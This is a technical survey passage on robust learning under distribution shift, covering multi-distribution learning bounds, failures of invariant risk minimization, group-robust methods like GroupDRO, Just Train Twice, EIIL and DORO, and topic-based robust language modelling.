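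Better features help most when a new domain changes the style of the pictures. Li and colleagues found that large pretrained models reduce errors from such changes but don't handle shifts in correlation well. The low worst-group scores of CLIP and Qwen3-VL on Waterbirds are consistent with the second finding.

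## How many domains and how much data each guarantee needs

Many of the experiments described so far trained on between two and five domains. The uncertainty set determines whether so few can support a worst-case guarantee. If it contains only mixtures of known domains, the learner just needs enough data from each. A guarantee for unseen domains also requires enough domains, and theorists dispute whether methods such as IRM can provide one with any realistic number of domains.

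### One predictor for many known distributions

The theory of the first case is called multi-distribution learning. A learner can draw examples from $k$ distributions and must find a predictor whose largest error over them is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible. The data it needs depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the allowed predictors, which is the largest number of inputs that they can label in every possible way. For one distribution, the learner needs about $d/\varepsilon$ examples if some allowed predictor is perfect and about $d/\varepsilon^2$ in general. All figures in this section omit constants and logarithmic factors. Learning each distribution separately multiplies the total by $k$.

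In 2017, Blum, Haghtalab, Procaccia and Qiao found a method that needs far less data when a perfect predictor exists. The learner trains on an equal mixture of all the distributions until its average error is at most $\varepsilon/2$. At most half of the distributions can then have an error above $\varepsilon$, because otherwise the average would exceed $\varepsilon/2$. The learner uses a small test sample from each distribution to find which ones have passed, then repeats the process with the rest. Seven rounds are enough for 100 distributions. Each round needs only one training sample of size $d/\varepsilon$, however many distributions are in the mixture, so the total, including the test samples, is about $(d+k)/\varepsilon$.

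When no perfect predictor exists, lowering the error on one distribution may raise it on another. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues handle this in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023) with a game much like GroupDRO's. In each round the learner finds the best predictor for the current weighted mixture, estimates that predictor's loss on every distribution and raises the weights where the loss is high. The learner reuses its training examples and draws new ones only when some distribution's weight has at least doubled since the last draw.

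The amount of training data needed from a distribution depends on the largest weight it ever receives. If each of the $k$ distributions had a weight near 1 at some point, the total would again be $k$ times as large. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can't happen. For example, a weight takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds to rise from 1/8 to 1/4, and at most eight distributions can have a weight of 1/8 at once. Since the algorithm runs for only about $\log(k)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, few distributions can reach 1/4. A longer argument covers the smaller weights, and the total comes to about $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$, which matches the known lower bound.

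The table compares the costs for $d=1{,}000$, $k=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$. The last row is for a kind of label noise explained below.

| Labels | Shared learning | Examples | Each distribution separately | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some predictor is perfect | $(d+k)/\varepsilon$ | 22,000 | $dk/\varepsilon$ | 2,000,000 |
| No assumption | $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ | 440,000 | $dk/\varepsilon^2$ | 40,000,000 |
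| Shared best classifier, bounded noise | $d/\varepsilon + k/\varepsilon^2$ | 60,000 | $dk/\varepsilon$ | 2,000,000 |

These numbers show how the need for data grows, but they are unsuitable for planning a study because the sample size in Zhang and colleagues' proof includes a constant factor of 40 million.

The result also depends on letting the algorithm return a random choice among the predictors from all its rounds, much as Wald let the statistician choose a decision at random. Zhang and colleagues prove that a learner that must return a single predictor from the original set needs about $dk/\varepsilon^2$ examples in the worst case, so the whole saving can disappear.

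### Asking for more data where it is needed

The saving also depends on choosing samples during training. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025) explain why with a construction in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*. To illustrate it with numbers, suppose that among 100 distributions, one takes 1,000 examples to learn, ten take 100 each and the other 89 take 10 each. The learner doesn't know which is which, and examples from one distribution reveal nothing about the others.

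A learner with three rounds can draw 10 examples from each of the 100 distributions, then 100 from each of the 11 it has not yet learnt, and then 1,000 from the last one, for a total of 3,100 examples. With two rounds, the best it can do with this approach is to draw 100 from every distribution and then 1,000 from the hardest, for a total of 11,000. With one round, it must draw 1,000 from each, for a total of 100,000.

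Haghtalab and colleagues prove that, when a perfect predictor exists, their method can use $r$ rounds to reduce the factor $k$ in front of $d$ to about $k^{2/r}$, and that no method with $r$ rounds can get below about $k^{1/r}$. Four rounds would reduce a factor of 100 to about 10. In the general case, their method needs about $\sqrt k$ rounds. For 100 distributions, that is about ten rounds, compared with about 1,800 for Zhang and colleagues' method at $\varepsilon=0.05$.

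A company that can order more labelled data from whichever region its model performs badly in could use this, but a researcher with a fixed collection of hospital records has only one round of data. GroupDRO can give more weight to a small hospital's patients, but the number of patients stays the same.

### What noisy labels cost

Peng reached almost the same bound as Zhang and colleagues at the same time, and concluded in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) that learning from many distributions takes no more data than learning from one. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, show that this fails for a realistic kind of noise. All distributions share one best classifier, but its answer may be wrong for a limited share of cases at any given input, say a quarter. A single distribution still needs only about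 $d/\varepsilon$ examples. With $k$ distributions the learner needs at least

$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon} + k\cdot\min\Big\{\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2},\,\frac{d}{\varepsilon}\Big\}.$$

The second term counts the examples needed for checking. A learner that has trained on a mixture must find out which distributions its predictor works on, and telling an error rate of 25% from one of 30% takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples in each distribution. The only alternative is to learn that distribution on its own, which takes $d/\varepsilon$ examples. Sharing therefore stops helping when $\varepsilon$ is as small as $1/d$. At $\varepsilon=0.001$, both approaches in the table's last row need about 100 million examples.

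A guarantee on regret requires even more examples here. When the learner doesn't know each distribution's lowest error in advance, coming within $\varepsilon$ of those errors adds a term of $k\sqrt d/\varepsilon$ to the sample size, about 63,000 examples at $\varepsilon=0.05$.

### Domains drawn at random

None of this covers a new hospital unless its patients resemble a mixture of the old ones. If the training hospitals are a random sample of all those that will use the model, their number limits how low a failure rate they can establish. Suppose a predictor, fixed in advance, fails in more than a share $\gamma$ of all domains. The chance that it works in all $n$ randomly drawn domains is below $(1-\gamma)^n$. At 95% confidence, success in all of four domains therefore rules out only failure rates above 53%. Ruling out failure rates above 5% takes 59 domains. If the learner picks the predictor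 from 1,000 candidates after seeing the data, one of them may have succeeded by luck, and the number of domains needed rises to 194.

Dwork and colleagues extend this reasoning to infinite sets of predictors. They fix an acceptable error $\tau$ and a margin $\alpha$. A set of domains is shattered if, for every way of splitting it in two, some allowed predictor has an error below $\tau-\alpha$ in every domain of the first part and above $\tau$ in every domain of the second. The domain shattering dimension, $G$, is the size of the largest shattered set. If ten hospitals are shattered, good results at nine of them do not show whether a predictor will work at the tenth, because some predictors that work at all nine also work at the tenth and others fail there.

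The learner in this theory minimises its largest error over the $n$ sampled domains. If some allowed predictor has an error slightly below $\tau-\alpha$ in every domain, then with high probability the learner's predictor has an error above $\tau$ in at most about a fraction $G/n$ of new domains. Dwork and colleagues also prove a lower bound of almost the same size, for a slightly enlarged family of domains and a somewhat stricter error threshold. ERM has no such guarantee. Suppose one predictor has an error of 0.3 in every domain, and another has errors of 0 in half the domains and 0.5 in the rest. ERM selects the second, which has the lower average error, however many domains are sampled.

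The dimension $G$ is 1 when all the domains are similar in a suitable sense. In general it can be as large as $d\log(1/\alpha)$, but never much larger. Any set of predictors that can be learnt from one distribution can therefore also be learnt across domains. In bad cases, though, the learner needs about as many domains as an ordinary learner needs examples, which is more than most projects could collect.

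### More domains, same shortcut

Adding domains may have no effect on pooled training. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) studies inputs with two binary features, one with a stable link to the label and one, the shortcut, whose link varies between domains. In one setting, the stable feature agrees with the label in 77.5% of cases, and the shortcut agrees in 90% on average across the training domains. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights then follows the shortcut.

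ERM scores the shortcut only by its average agreement with the label across the training domains. Nine domains with 97.5% agreement and one with 22.5% also average 90%, so ERM would follow the shortcut even though it is wrong on most examples in the tenth domain. More data makes this choice more certain. A learner choosing between the two features on 600 examples picks the shortcut with probability at least 99%. Whether this does harm depends on the new domain. If the shortcut agrees with the label in 85% of cases there, it beats the stable feature, but if it agrees in only 35%, the error is 65%.

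IRM compares the domains instead of averaging them, so it could notice the odd one out. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, asked how many domains it needs for this. In their model, nature first draws a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and then two sets of hidden features:

$$z_c \sim N(y\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_e \sim N(y\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I),\qquad x = f(z_c, z_e).$$

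The features $z_c$ behave the same way in every domain. The $d_e$ features in $z_e$ have a mean and variance that change with the domain $e$. The learner is given only $x$, which scrambles both sets in a way that is reversible in principle. It has unlimited data from each of $m$ training domains, so any failure comes from the objective or from having too few domains.

When $f$ and the representation are linear, IRM has a sharp threshold at $m = d_e$. If $m > d_e$, then except in a negligible set of cases, no non-trivial solution that meets IRM's constraint uses the changing features, and IRM finds the invariant predictor. If $m\le d_e$ and the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some predictor that uses the changing features also meets the constraint and has lower risk than the invariant predictor, so IRM selects it.

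The proof of the second part builds a changing feature that looks stable. To separate two normal distributions with means $v$ and $-v$ and variance $s^2$, the best coefficient is $2v/s^2$. Now combine the changing features into one number $p\cdot z_e$, where $p$ has length one. Its mean is $y\,p\cdot\mu_e$ and its variance is $\sigma_e^2$. If

$$p\cdot\mu_e = c\,\sigma_e^2 \quad\text{in every training domain},$$

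then the best coefficient is $2c$ in all of them, and IRM has no reason to reject the feature. This is one equation per domain, and there are $d_e$ directions to choose from. Each further domain removes one direction until none is left.

In an example with two training domains, two changing features have variance 1 and means of $(2,1)$ in one domain and $(1,2)$ in the other. Their sum, divided by $\sqrt2$, has a mean of 2.12 in both domains. A classifier that uses only this scaled sum misclassifies 1.7% of cases, while one that uses only an invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1 misclassifies 15.9%. IRM uses the scaled sum and the invariant feature together and gets an error of about 1%. In a new domain where the changing features have mean $(-2,-1)$, its error is 93%. A third training domain with mean $(2,-1)$ would have prevented this, because the scaled sum has a mean of 0.71 there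 rather than 2.12.

For images with 50 changing features, Arjovsky and colleagues' Theorem 9 requires 53 domains in a comparable case, but they left open whether fewer might be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that in their model 51 are enough and 50 are not. If only colour changes, two domains are enough, and Colored MNIST provides two. Its colours are not normally distributed, so Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem doesn't strictly apply, but the count fits IRM's success there.

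### Predictors that switch outside the training data

With a flexible network, having more domains no longer helps by itself. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that is invariant on almost all the training data but behaves like ERM almost everywhere else.

Suppose there are 100 changing features, each with variance 1. The changing part of an example then nearly always lies about 10 units from its mean. If a ball of radius 14 surrounds the mean for each label in each training domain, fewer than four training examples in a million fall outside all the balls. The representation passes on only the invariant features inside the balls and all features outside them, where the final classifier weights the features as ERM would.

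IRMv1's penalty is a squared gradient averaged over the training data, so examples this rare hardly affect it. The predictor also has a lower risk than the invariant one on those few examples, so it can score better on the whole objective. Now suppose the means of a test domain lie 20 units from every training mean. The nearest ball begins nearly six standard deviations away, so almost every test example falls outside the balls, where the predictor behaves as ERM would. If the changing features are also reversed strongly enough, and the training domains resembled each other, the error is about 97.5% or more.

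Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to several rivals of IRM, including the penalty on the variance of the risks. They conclude that these methods do not really improve on ERM in the nonlinear case, because they work only when the training domains roughly cover the possible ones, and then ERM or worst-case training should work as well. The last step seems insufficiently justified for ERM, which in Li's model can rely on a shortcut that one of its training domains reverses.

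The theorem also shows only that such a predictor exists, not that gradient descent would find it. A real network would have to learn to change its behaviour in a region where it has almost no data. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, add that the construction needs training domains that barely overlap, so that the representation can memorise them. The theorem does establish that a low IRMv1 objective does not guarantee good performance on distant domains.

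### A condition that colour can satisfy

Kamath and colleagues found a failure that can occur without an unusual network. They reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, the digit's class and its colour. The digit's class matches the label in 90% of cases in every domain. Colour matches the label in 80% in one training domain, 75% in the other and 10% in the test domain.

With labels of $+1$ and $-1$, let the predictor take its sign from the digit, and output a number of size $a$ when digit and colour agree and of size $b$ when they disagree. IRMv1's condition is that scaling all the predictions up or down can't reduce the squared error in any domain. If colour is wrong in a share $\beta$ of cases, this means

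$$(0.9-0.8\beta)\,a^2 + (0.1+0.8\beta)\,b^2 = (0.9-\beta)\,a + (\beta-0.1)\,b.$$

Both sides are linear in $\beta$, so an equation that holds in two domains holds in all of them. Comparing the terms in $\beta$ gives either $a=b$ or $a+b=1.25$. The first case gives either the invariant predictor, $a=b=0.8$, or one that always predicts zero. The second gives a predictor with $a\approx0.96$ and $b\approx0.29$, which is much less confident when the colour disagrees. The table gives half the mean squared error.

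| Predictor | $a$ | $b$ | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Invariant | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | **0.18** |
| IRMv1, very large penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The last two predictors both meet the condition, and IRMv1 selects the one with the lower training loss, which depends on colour more than ERM's predictor does. Extra training domains don't help as long as colour mispredicts the label in fewer than 28% of cases in each, since the colour-dependent predictor already meets the condition in every possible domain.

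The problem arises because the final classifier must be linear. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that a single number does as well as any linear classifier, but a linear classifier can only rescale the output. Full IRM rejects this predictor because its classifier can assign a separate value to each output, and the outputs 0.96 and 0.29 go with different average labels in different domains.

In this example all three predictors classify by the digit, so they have the same accuracy and differ only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on coloured digits with these proportions, IRMv1 had about the same test loss as ERM, but with the original proportions it did much better.

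When several predictors are invariant, even full IRM can choose one whose worst-case risk is higher than another's, because it minimises average training risk among them. In another of their examples, one invariant predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every domain, and a second has a loss of $0.47+0.09\,\theta$, where $\theta$ varies between domains from about $-0.17$ to $0.33$. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training domains, IRM picks the second, whose loss can reach almost 0.50 in other domains.

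### Extrapolation in the online game

Rosenfeld and colleagues compared interpolation and extrapolation in an online game in which an adversary picks a new combination of the domains in every round. When the adversary may use only mixtures, ERM's cumulative regret grows like $\log T$ over $T$ rounds. The regret the adversary can force depends on how strongly the domains pull the predictor in different directions, not directly on how many domains there are.

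Risk extrapolation allows negative weights, so the adversary can subtract one convex risk from another and produce a function with many local minima. Rosenfeld and colleagues use this to encode the problem of finding the size of a network's largest stable set, a set of nodes with no links between them. A learner whose average regret fell to zero in polynomial time could estimate that size to within a factor of two, which is NP-hard. No such learner exists unless P = NP, even if the adversary has to fix all its moves before the game starts.

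They describe the gap as exponential, but NP-hardness only rules out polynomial-time methods, if P and NP differ. It does not establish the exact running time. It also concerns the hardest instances, which use carefully designed losses.

The gap in data between extrapolation and interpolation is much smaller. For extrapolation, a learner with unlimited computing power can keep its regret over $T$ rounds to about $\sqrt T$ by adding random noise to ERM's objective, and no method improves on that rate. After 10,000 rounds, the average regret per round would be on the order of 0.01 for extrapolation and 0.001 for interpolation.

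### Attempts to rescue the guarantee

Strengthening the IRMv1 penalty makes the failure in the two-bit example worse, because reliance on colour increases as the penalty grows. It wouldn't help much against the switching predictor either. A training set of 60,000 images would probably contain no example outside the balls, and a penalty computed from those images can't depend on how the predictor behaves on other inputs.

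Another proposal adds an information bottleneck, which favours the representation that carries the least information among those that predict well and meet the invariance condition. This makes sense when the stable features already determine the label. In a version of Li's model where the stable feature always matches the label, ERM still gives the shortcut some weight, though never enough to cause a mistake. An information bottleneck would remove the shortcut, because it adds nothing to what the stable feature provides about the label.

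The bottleneck is less useful when the labels are noisy. In the example with means $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, the invariant feature and the misleading combination are each a single number, but the misleading combination predicts the label far better. A limit on information that allows only one of them would therefore favour the misleading combination. The switching predictor would also satisfy a limit on average information, because it passes on the extra features in so few training cases.

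Assumptions about how the domains are related can reduce the number needed. Kamath and colleagues suppose that a few parameters generate all the domains and that every probability is an analytic function of those parameters, so its behaviour in any small region of parameter values determines it everywhere. With finitely many inputs and labels, almost any two domains then suffice for full IRM to identify every predictor that is invariant across the whole family. Continuity is not enough, because they construct a continuous family in which even infinitely many training domains, covering a quarter of the parameter's range, give the wrong answer about the rest.

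The result assumes that the learner knows the two distributions exactly. In finite samples, estimated correlations are slightly off, and usually no useful predictor is exactly invariant. Kamath and colleagues simulate this error in the two-bit model with three training domains, where colour indicates the wrong label in 10%, 20% and 30% of cases and the digit does so in 25%. They shift these percentages by at most half a percentage point. IRM with a linear final classifier found the invariant predictor before the shift but always predicts zero after it. IRMv1 with a moderate penalty tolerates such errors better, and Kamath and colleagues suggest that raising the penalty slowly as the data accumulate may recover the solution for exact distributions.

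## What happens when the groups are unknown or badly chosen

GroupDRO limits the error on every mixture of the groups it is given, and IRM compares the domains it is given. If these groups or domains are badly chosen, a guarantee can be correct and still not cover the population that matters. The people who choose them may not know which features could mislead a model, or may have no right to record those features.

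### Groups that are too broad or too narrow

Suppose a hospital network records only whether patients are urban or rural. A model misdiagnoses 10% of urban patients. Nine in ten rural patients go to clinics with a modern scanner, where the model misdiagnoses 5%, and the rest go to clinics with an old scanner, where it misdiagnoses 50%. The overall error for rural patients is 9.5%, so GroupDRO would give more weight to urban patients. It would correctly guarantee an error of at most 10% on any mixture of the two groups, but the model would still misdiagnose 50% of patients at a new clinic with an old scanner.

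Dividing the patients more finely would expose this failure only if each group were large enough for its error to be measured reliably. Suppose another model has a true error of 10% for every kind of patient, and the network divides 1,000 test patients into 100 groups of ten. The probability that at least one group has a measured error of 40% or more by chance alone is 72%. A group with a true error of 50% would have a measured error of 30% or less about one time in six.

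Sagawa and colleagues tested GroupDRO with an imperfect list of attributes on CelebA, where gender is the misleading attribute for predicting hair colour. They replaced gender with whether the person wears lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes (glasses, a smile, a double chin and an oval face), which gave 64 groups. GroupDRO then reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when it used the right groups and 37.8% for ERM. The result is encouraging, but lipstick is a close substitute for gender, and CelebA has about 2,500 training pictures per group on average, even with 64 groups. On Waterbirds, four irrelevant attributes could split the 56 waterbirds on land into 16 groups of three or four pictures.

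Sometimes the groups can be read directly from the data. Konti and colleagues group patients by which medical tests they have had. Ten tests allow 1,023 combinations, so small groups are again a problem. Because they minimise the largest regret, they must estimate each group's lowest achievable loss. An estimate that is too high would hide a failure, so they lower each estimate by a margin that is larger for smaller groups. They report up to 79% lower worst-group loss than competing methods when the groups differed in their lowest achievable loss or when a good model could not be trained on one group alone.

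### Protecting every group above a certain size

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, do not require a list of groups. They consider services such as speech recognition, whose users belong to unknown groups. People who get poor results stop using the service, so their group supplies less data and the next model may serve it even worse.

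If every group makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data, no group's average loss can exceed the average over the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest losses. This average is called the conditional value at risk. Minimising it limits the risk in every group without identifying the groups, but the user needs to know how small the smallest group might be. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, pursue the broader aim of good performance on almost all inputs.

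Hashimoto and colleagues use a Pearson ball of radius $(1/\alpha-1)^2$ instead of the worst fraction of the data. For $\alpha=0.1$ the radius is 81, but a ball of radius 9 already contains every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, so their bound is looser than necessary.

Even the bound from the worst fraction is tight only when people in the same group have similar losses. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the population and all its members have a loss of 0.5. In the majority, people who make up another 10% of the population have a loss of 0.9, and the rest have a loss of 0.1. The worst tenth of the data then comes entirely from the majority, so the bound is 0.9 and training concentrates on the hardest cases in a group whose average loss is only 0.19.

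The method did help in a test of text autocompletion. Hashimoto and colleagues trained models on tweets in two dialects, paid people to retype tweets with the models' help, and used their survey answers to simulate a changing population of users. For the minority dialect, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of people willing to continue rose from 0.70 to 0.85. They still consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans or admissions, because the people with the highest losses may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination.

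### Using a first model's mistakes

Training on the worst fraction reselects the hardest examples at every step, whereas *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) selects them only once. The method trains an ordinary network for a limited time, collects the training examples it misclassifies, and then trains a second network on data in which each of those examples appears many times. The method relies on the first network learning the shortcut early, so that its mistakes fall mostly in groups where the shortcut fails.

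In the Waterbirds dataset, pictures of waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training data but 19.1% of the first network's mistakes. The network misclassified 87.5% of these pictures. Replacing each mistake with another picture from the same group hardly changed the result, so the mix of groups seems to matter more than the particular pictures. The mistakes have to be collected before the network fits every training example, because after that there are none. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) also warns that the first stage can fail through overfitting.

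The table gives the worst-group accuracy, in per cent, that Liu and colleagues reported. Learning from Failure, an earlier method, trains a deliberately biased network alongside the main one and gives more weight to examples that the biased network does poorly on.

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
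| Worst fraction | No | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| Learning from Failure | No | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 58.8 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

Just Train Twice closes three quarters of the gap between ERM and GroupDRO on average, but the ERM scores in this comparison are low. When Idrissi and colleagues searched a wider range of settings, ERM came within 1.5 points of Just Train Twice on both image datasets. The gains on the two text datasets look more reliable, although Liu and colleagues note that balancing the labels alone does about as well as GroupDRO on CivilComments. GroupDRO's lead there may also be small because it trained on four broad groups but was tested on 16 overlapping ones.

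Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, use a first model to construct domains. Their method, EIIL, starts from a fixed reference model $\tilde\Phi$, usually one trained by ERM. Let $q_i(e)$ be the probability of assigning example $i$ to domain $e$. EIIL chooses these probabilities to make the following gradient as large as possible:

$$\Big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}\;\frac1N\sum_i q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w\,\tilde\Phi(x_i),\,y_i\big)\Big\|.$$

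The search maximises the size of the gradient that IRMv1 tries to make small, so it finds domains in which the reference model is as far from invariant as possible. A new model then trains on those domains with IRM or GroupDRO. If the reference model uses only the spurious feature, an ideal division puts the examples where that feature agrees with the label in one domain and the rest in the other.

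On Colored MNIST, this division separates the colours much more sharply than the original domains do. IRM's test accuracy was 68.4% with the inferred domains and 65.5% with the original ones. On Waterbirds, GroupDRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.7% with inferred groups and 84.6% with the true groups, compared with 60.3% for ERM.

Creager and colleagues also show when EIIL fails. If fewer than 10% of the labels in Colored MNIST are wrong, ordinary training learns the digits' shapes, as it should. EIIL then divides the data by whether shape agrees with the label, and IRM learns to ignore shape. A user without group labels may not know whether ordinary training has already learned the right feature.

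### Labels for choosing the settings

None of these methods needs group labels for training, but all the scores in the table come from settings chosen by worst-group accuracy on group-labelled validation data. The next table shows the results when Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead.

| Method | Waterbirds, by worst group | Waterbirds, by average | CelebA, by worst group | CelebA, by average |
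|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst fraction | 75.9 | 62.0 | 64.4 | 36.1 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 44.1 | 77.2 | 24.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 62.5 | 81.1 | 40.6 |

Fairly few group labels can be enough. Just Train Twice reached 86.9% accuracy on Waterbirds with 119 labelled validation pictures, but fell to 76.0% with half as many. The larger difficulty is knowing which groups to label. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tried several ways of choosing a model without group labels, such as picking the one with the lowest loss on the worst fraction of examples, and found none satisfactory.

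Validation data with group labels can also be used for training, as in last-layer retraining. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) retrains the final classifier on a separate part of the data and reports results that compare well with GroupDRO and Just Train Twice, even when only the validation set has group labels.

### One dataset, two possible shortcuts

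Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that pooled data alone cannot identify the invariant features. Their example has two binary features, which can stand for the shape and colour of a digit.

| Shape agrees with label | Colour agrees with label | Share of pooled data |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 63.75% |
| Yes | No | 11.25% |
| No | Yes | 21.25% |
| No | No | 3.75% |

Two different processes could have produced these figures. In the first, shape determines the label, a quarter of the labels are flipped, and colour agrees with the label in 80% of cases in one domain and 90% in the other. In the second, colour determines the label, 15% of the labels are flipped, and shape agrees with the label in 80% of cases in one domain and 70% in the other. If the two domains are equally large, both processes produce the same pooled data. Any method that sees only those data must learn the same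 predictor in both cases, and that predictor will rely on an unstable feature in at least one of them.

Lin and colleagues tested this by building a second version of Colored MNIST in which colour is the stable feature. The table gives percentage accuracy in a test domain where the unstable feature is reversed.

| Method | Knows the training domains | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
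| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL's success on the original dataset therefore depended on the assumption that ordinary training would learn the unstable feature, which happened to be true there. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) gives a similar impossibility result for graph data and reports that two methods of inferring domains did worse than ERM.

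Inference can still work despite this result, because people often know something beyond the inputs and labels. Lin and colleagues use information such as the time or place of each observation. Their method divides the data using only this information, and looks for the division across which the current model is least invariant. They prove that it finds the invariant features under certain conditions on the extra information. A user still has to judge whether time or place tracks the unstable feature, but that may be easier than naming the feature.

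### Wrong labels and high losses

Mislabelled examples tend to have high losses, so a method that looks for the worst cases will find them. If 2% of the labels are wrong and the smallest group makes up 1% of the data, the 1% of examples with the highest losses could consist entirely of labelling mistakes.

Zhai and colleagues demonstrated the problem on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will reoffend. Training on the worst cases was less accurate than ERM and fluctuated widely. They then removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples in rounds, each time training an ERM model and dropping the 200 examples with the highest loss. On the remaining data, training on the worst cases became stable and accurate. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels made it unstable again but hardly affected ERM. The experiment with flipped labels is cleaner evidence, because the removed examples may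 have included difficult but correct cases.

Even when the domains are known, noise in the measured losses can make GroupDRO give too much weight to the wrong domain. In *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied GroupDRO to a small language model learning mathematics, coding and instruction-following from three expert models. The domain with the highest measured loss changed 52 times in 145 steps, and the gap between the two worst domains was often smaller than the noise. A brief spike in the loss on code raised that domain's weight from 0.30 to 0.56. Because each update multiplies the previous weights, the weight stayed high to the end of training, although code was no longer the worst domain. Chen, Lin and colleagues limit the effect of such spikes by clipping each measured loss to a range around its recent median.

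Zhai and colleagues' remedy, DORO, discards the fraction $\varepsilon$ of examples with the highest losses in each training batch, then trains on the fraction $\alpha$ of the remaining examples with the highest losses. With $\varepsilon=1\%$ and $\alpha=10\%$, it would discard ten examples from a batch of 1,000 and train on the next 99. Compared with training on the worst fraction without discarding any examples, DORO raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 72.2% on CelebA and from 63.9% to 68.0% on CivilComments. These experiments also used group labels to select the models.

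The guarantee is weak for rare groups. If $\sigma^2$ limits the average squared loss, Zhai and colleagues' bound on the worst group's risk is never below

$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}.$$

The smallest CelebA group in their tests makes up about 0.8% of the data, and discarding 0.5% worked best. With those values the bound is at least $27\sigma$, which is too high to be useful in most cases.

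Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, object that nobody has shown DORO's algorithm to come close to the solution described in its theory. They treat corruption of the training data and later changes in the population as separate problems. An adversary may replace a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training examples, and the test distribution may then be anywhere in a Wasserstein ball around the clean distribution. For linear models with suitable losses, the worst case over that ball is the average loss plus a penalty on large coefficients. The learner therefore only has to protect an average from corrupted examples, and robust statistics has efficient methods for this. The error is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$ and doesn't grow with the number of input variables. But a small Wasserstein ball generally doesn't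 include a population made up of one rare group.

Discarding the examples with the highest losses can also remove the people whom worst-case training is meant to protect. Blond men make up 0.85% of CelebA's training pictures. If a network relies on gender, their pictures may have the highest losses, and discarding 0.5% of the data could remove more than half of them. Hashimoto and colleagues had left open whether a method could both protect unknown groups and resist outliers. DORO's results suggest that one can on some datasets, but no rule based on losses alone can always distinguish members of an unknown group from outliers.

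Suppose 1% of a hospital's X-rays look healthy but are labelled "diseased". If the labels are clerical mistakes, the learner should ignore them. If the patients have an early form of the disease, these may be the cases that most need more weight. The images, labels and losses are the same either way, so someone has to check the patients' records to find out.

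## Worst-group training in language models

Developers usually record where the text in a language model's training set came from, so they can treat sources such as web pages, code and books as groups without inferring groups from losses. They then train one model on all the sources and offer it for general use. Worst-group training might improve such a model on the source where it does worst without helping on text and tasks that belong to none of the sources, or it might do the reverse.

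### Restaurant reviews among the news

A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 32 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely words.

Unrelated training text can make this worse. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, trained a model on Yelp reviews and measured a perplexity of 32 on other Yelp reviews. When they trained on a mixture of 10% reviews and 90% news, the perplexity on reviews rose to 43.

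Oren and colleagues' remedy, topic CVaR, automatically sorts the sentences into ten topics. It then minimises the average loss over the worst mixture of topics, where no topic may count for more than $1/\alpha$ times its share of the training data. This is the conditional value at risk applied to topics rather than single examples. When they let the weights on single sentences vary freely instead, perplexity on reviews exceeded 80, because the worst cases could consist entirely of garbled sentences.

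Some topics are also harder to predict than others, however good the model. Oren and colleagues therefore subtract from each topic's loss an estimate of the lowest average loss any model could reach on that topic, which turns the loss into regret. They get the estimate from a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it. The estimate can be too high or too low, as long as the error is the same for every topic. Without this correction, training concentrated almost entirely on news, which is less predictable than reviews.

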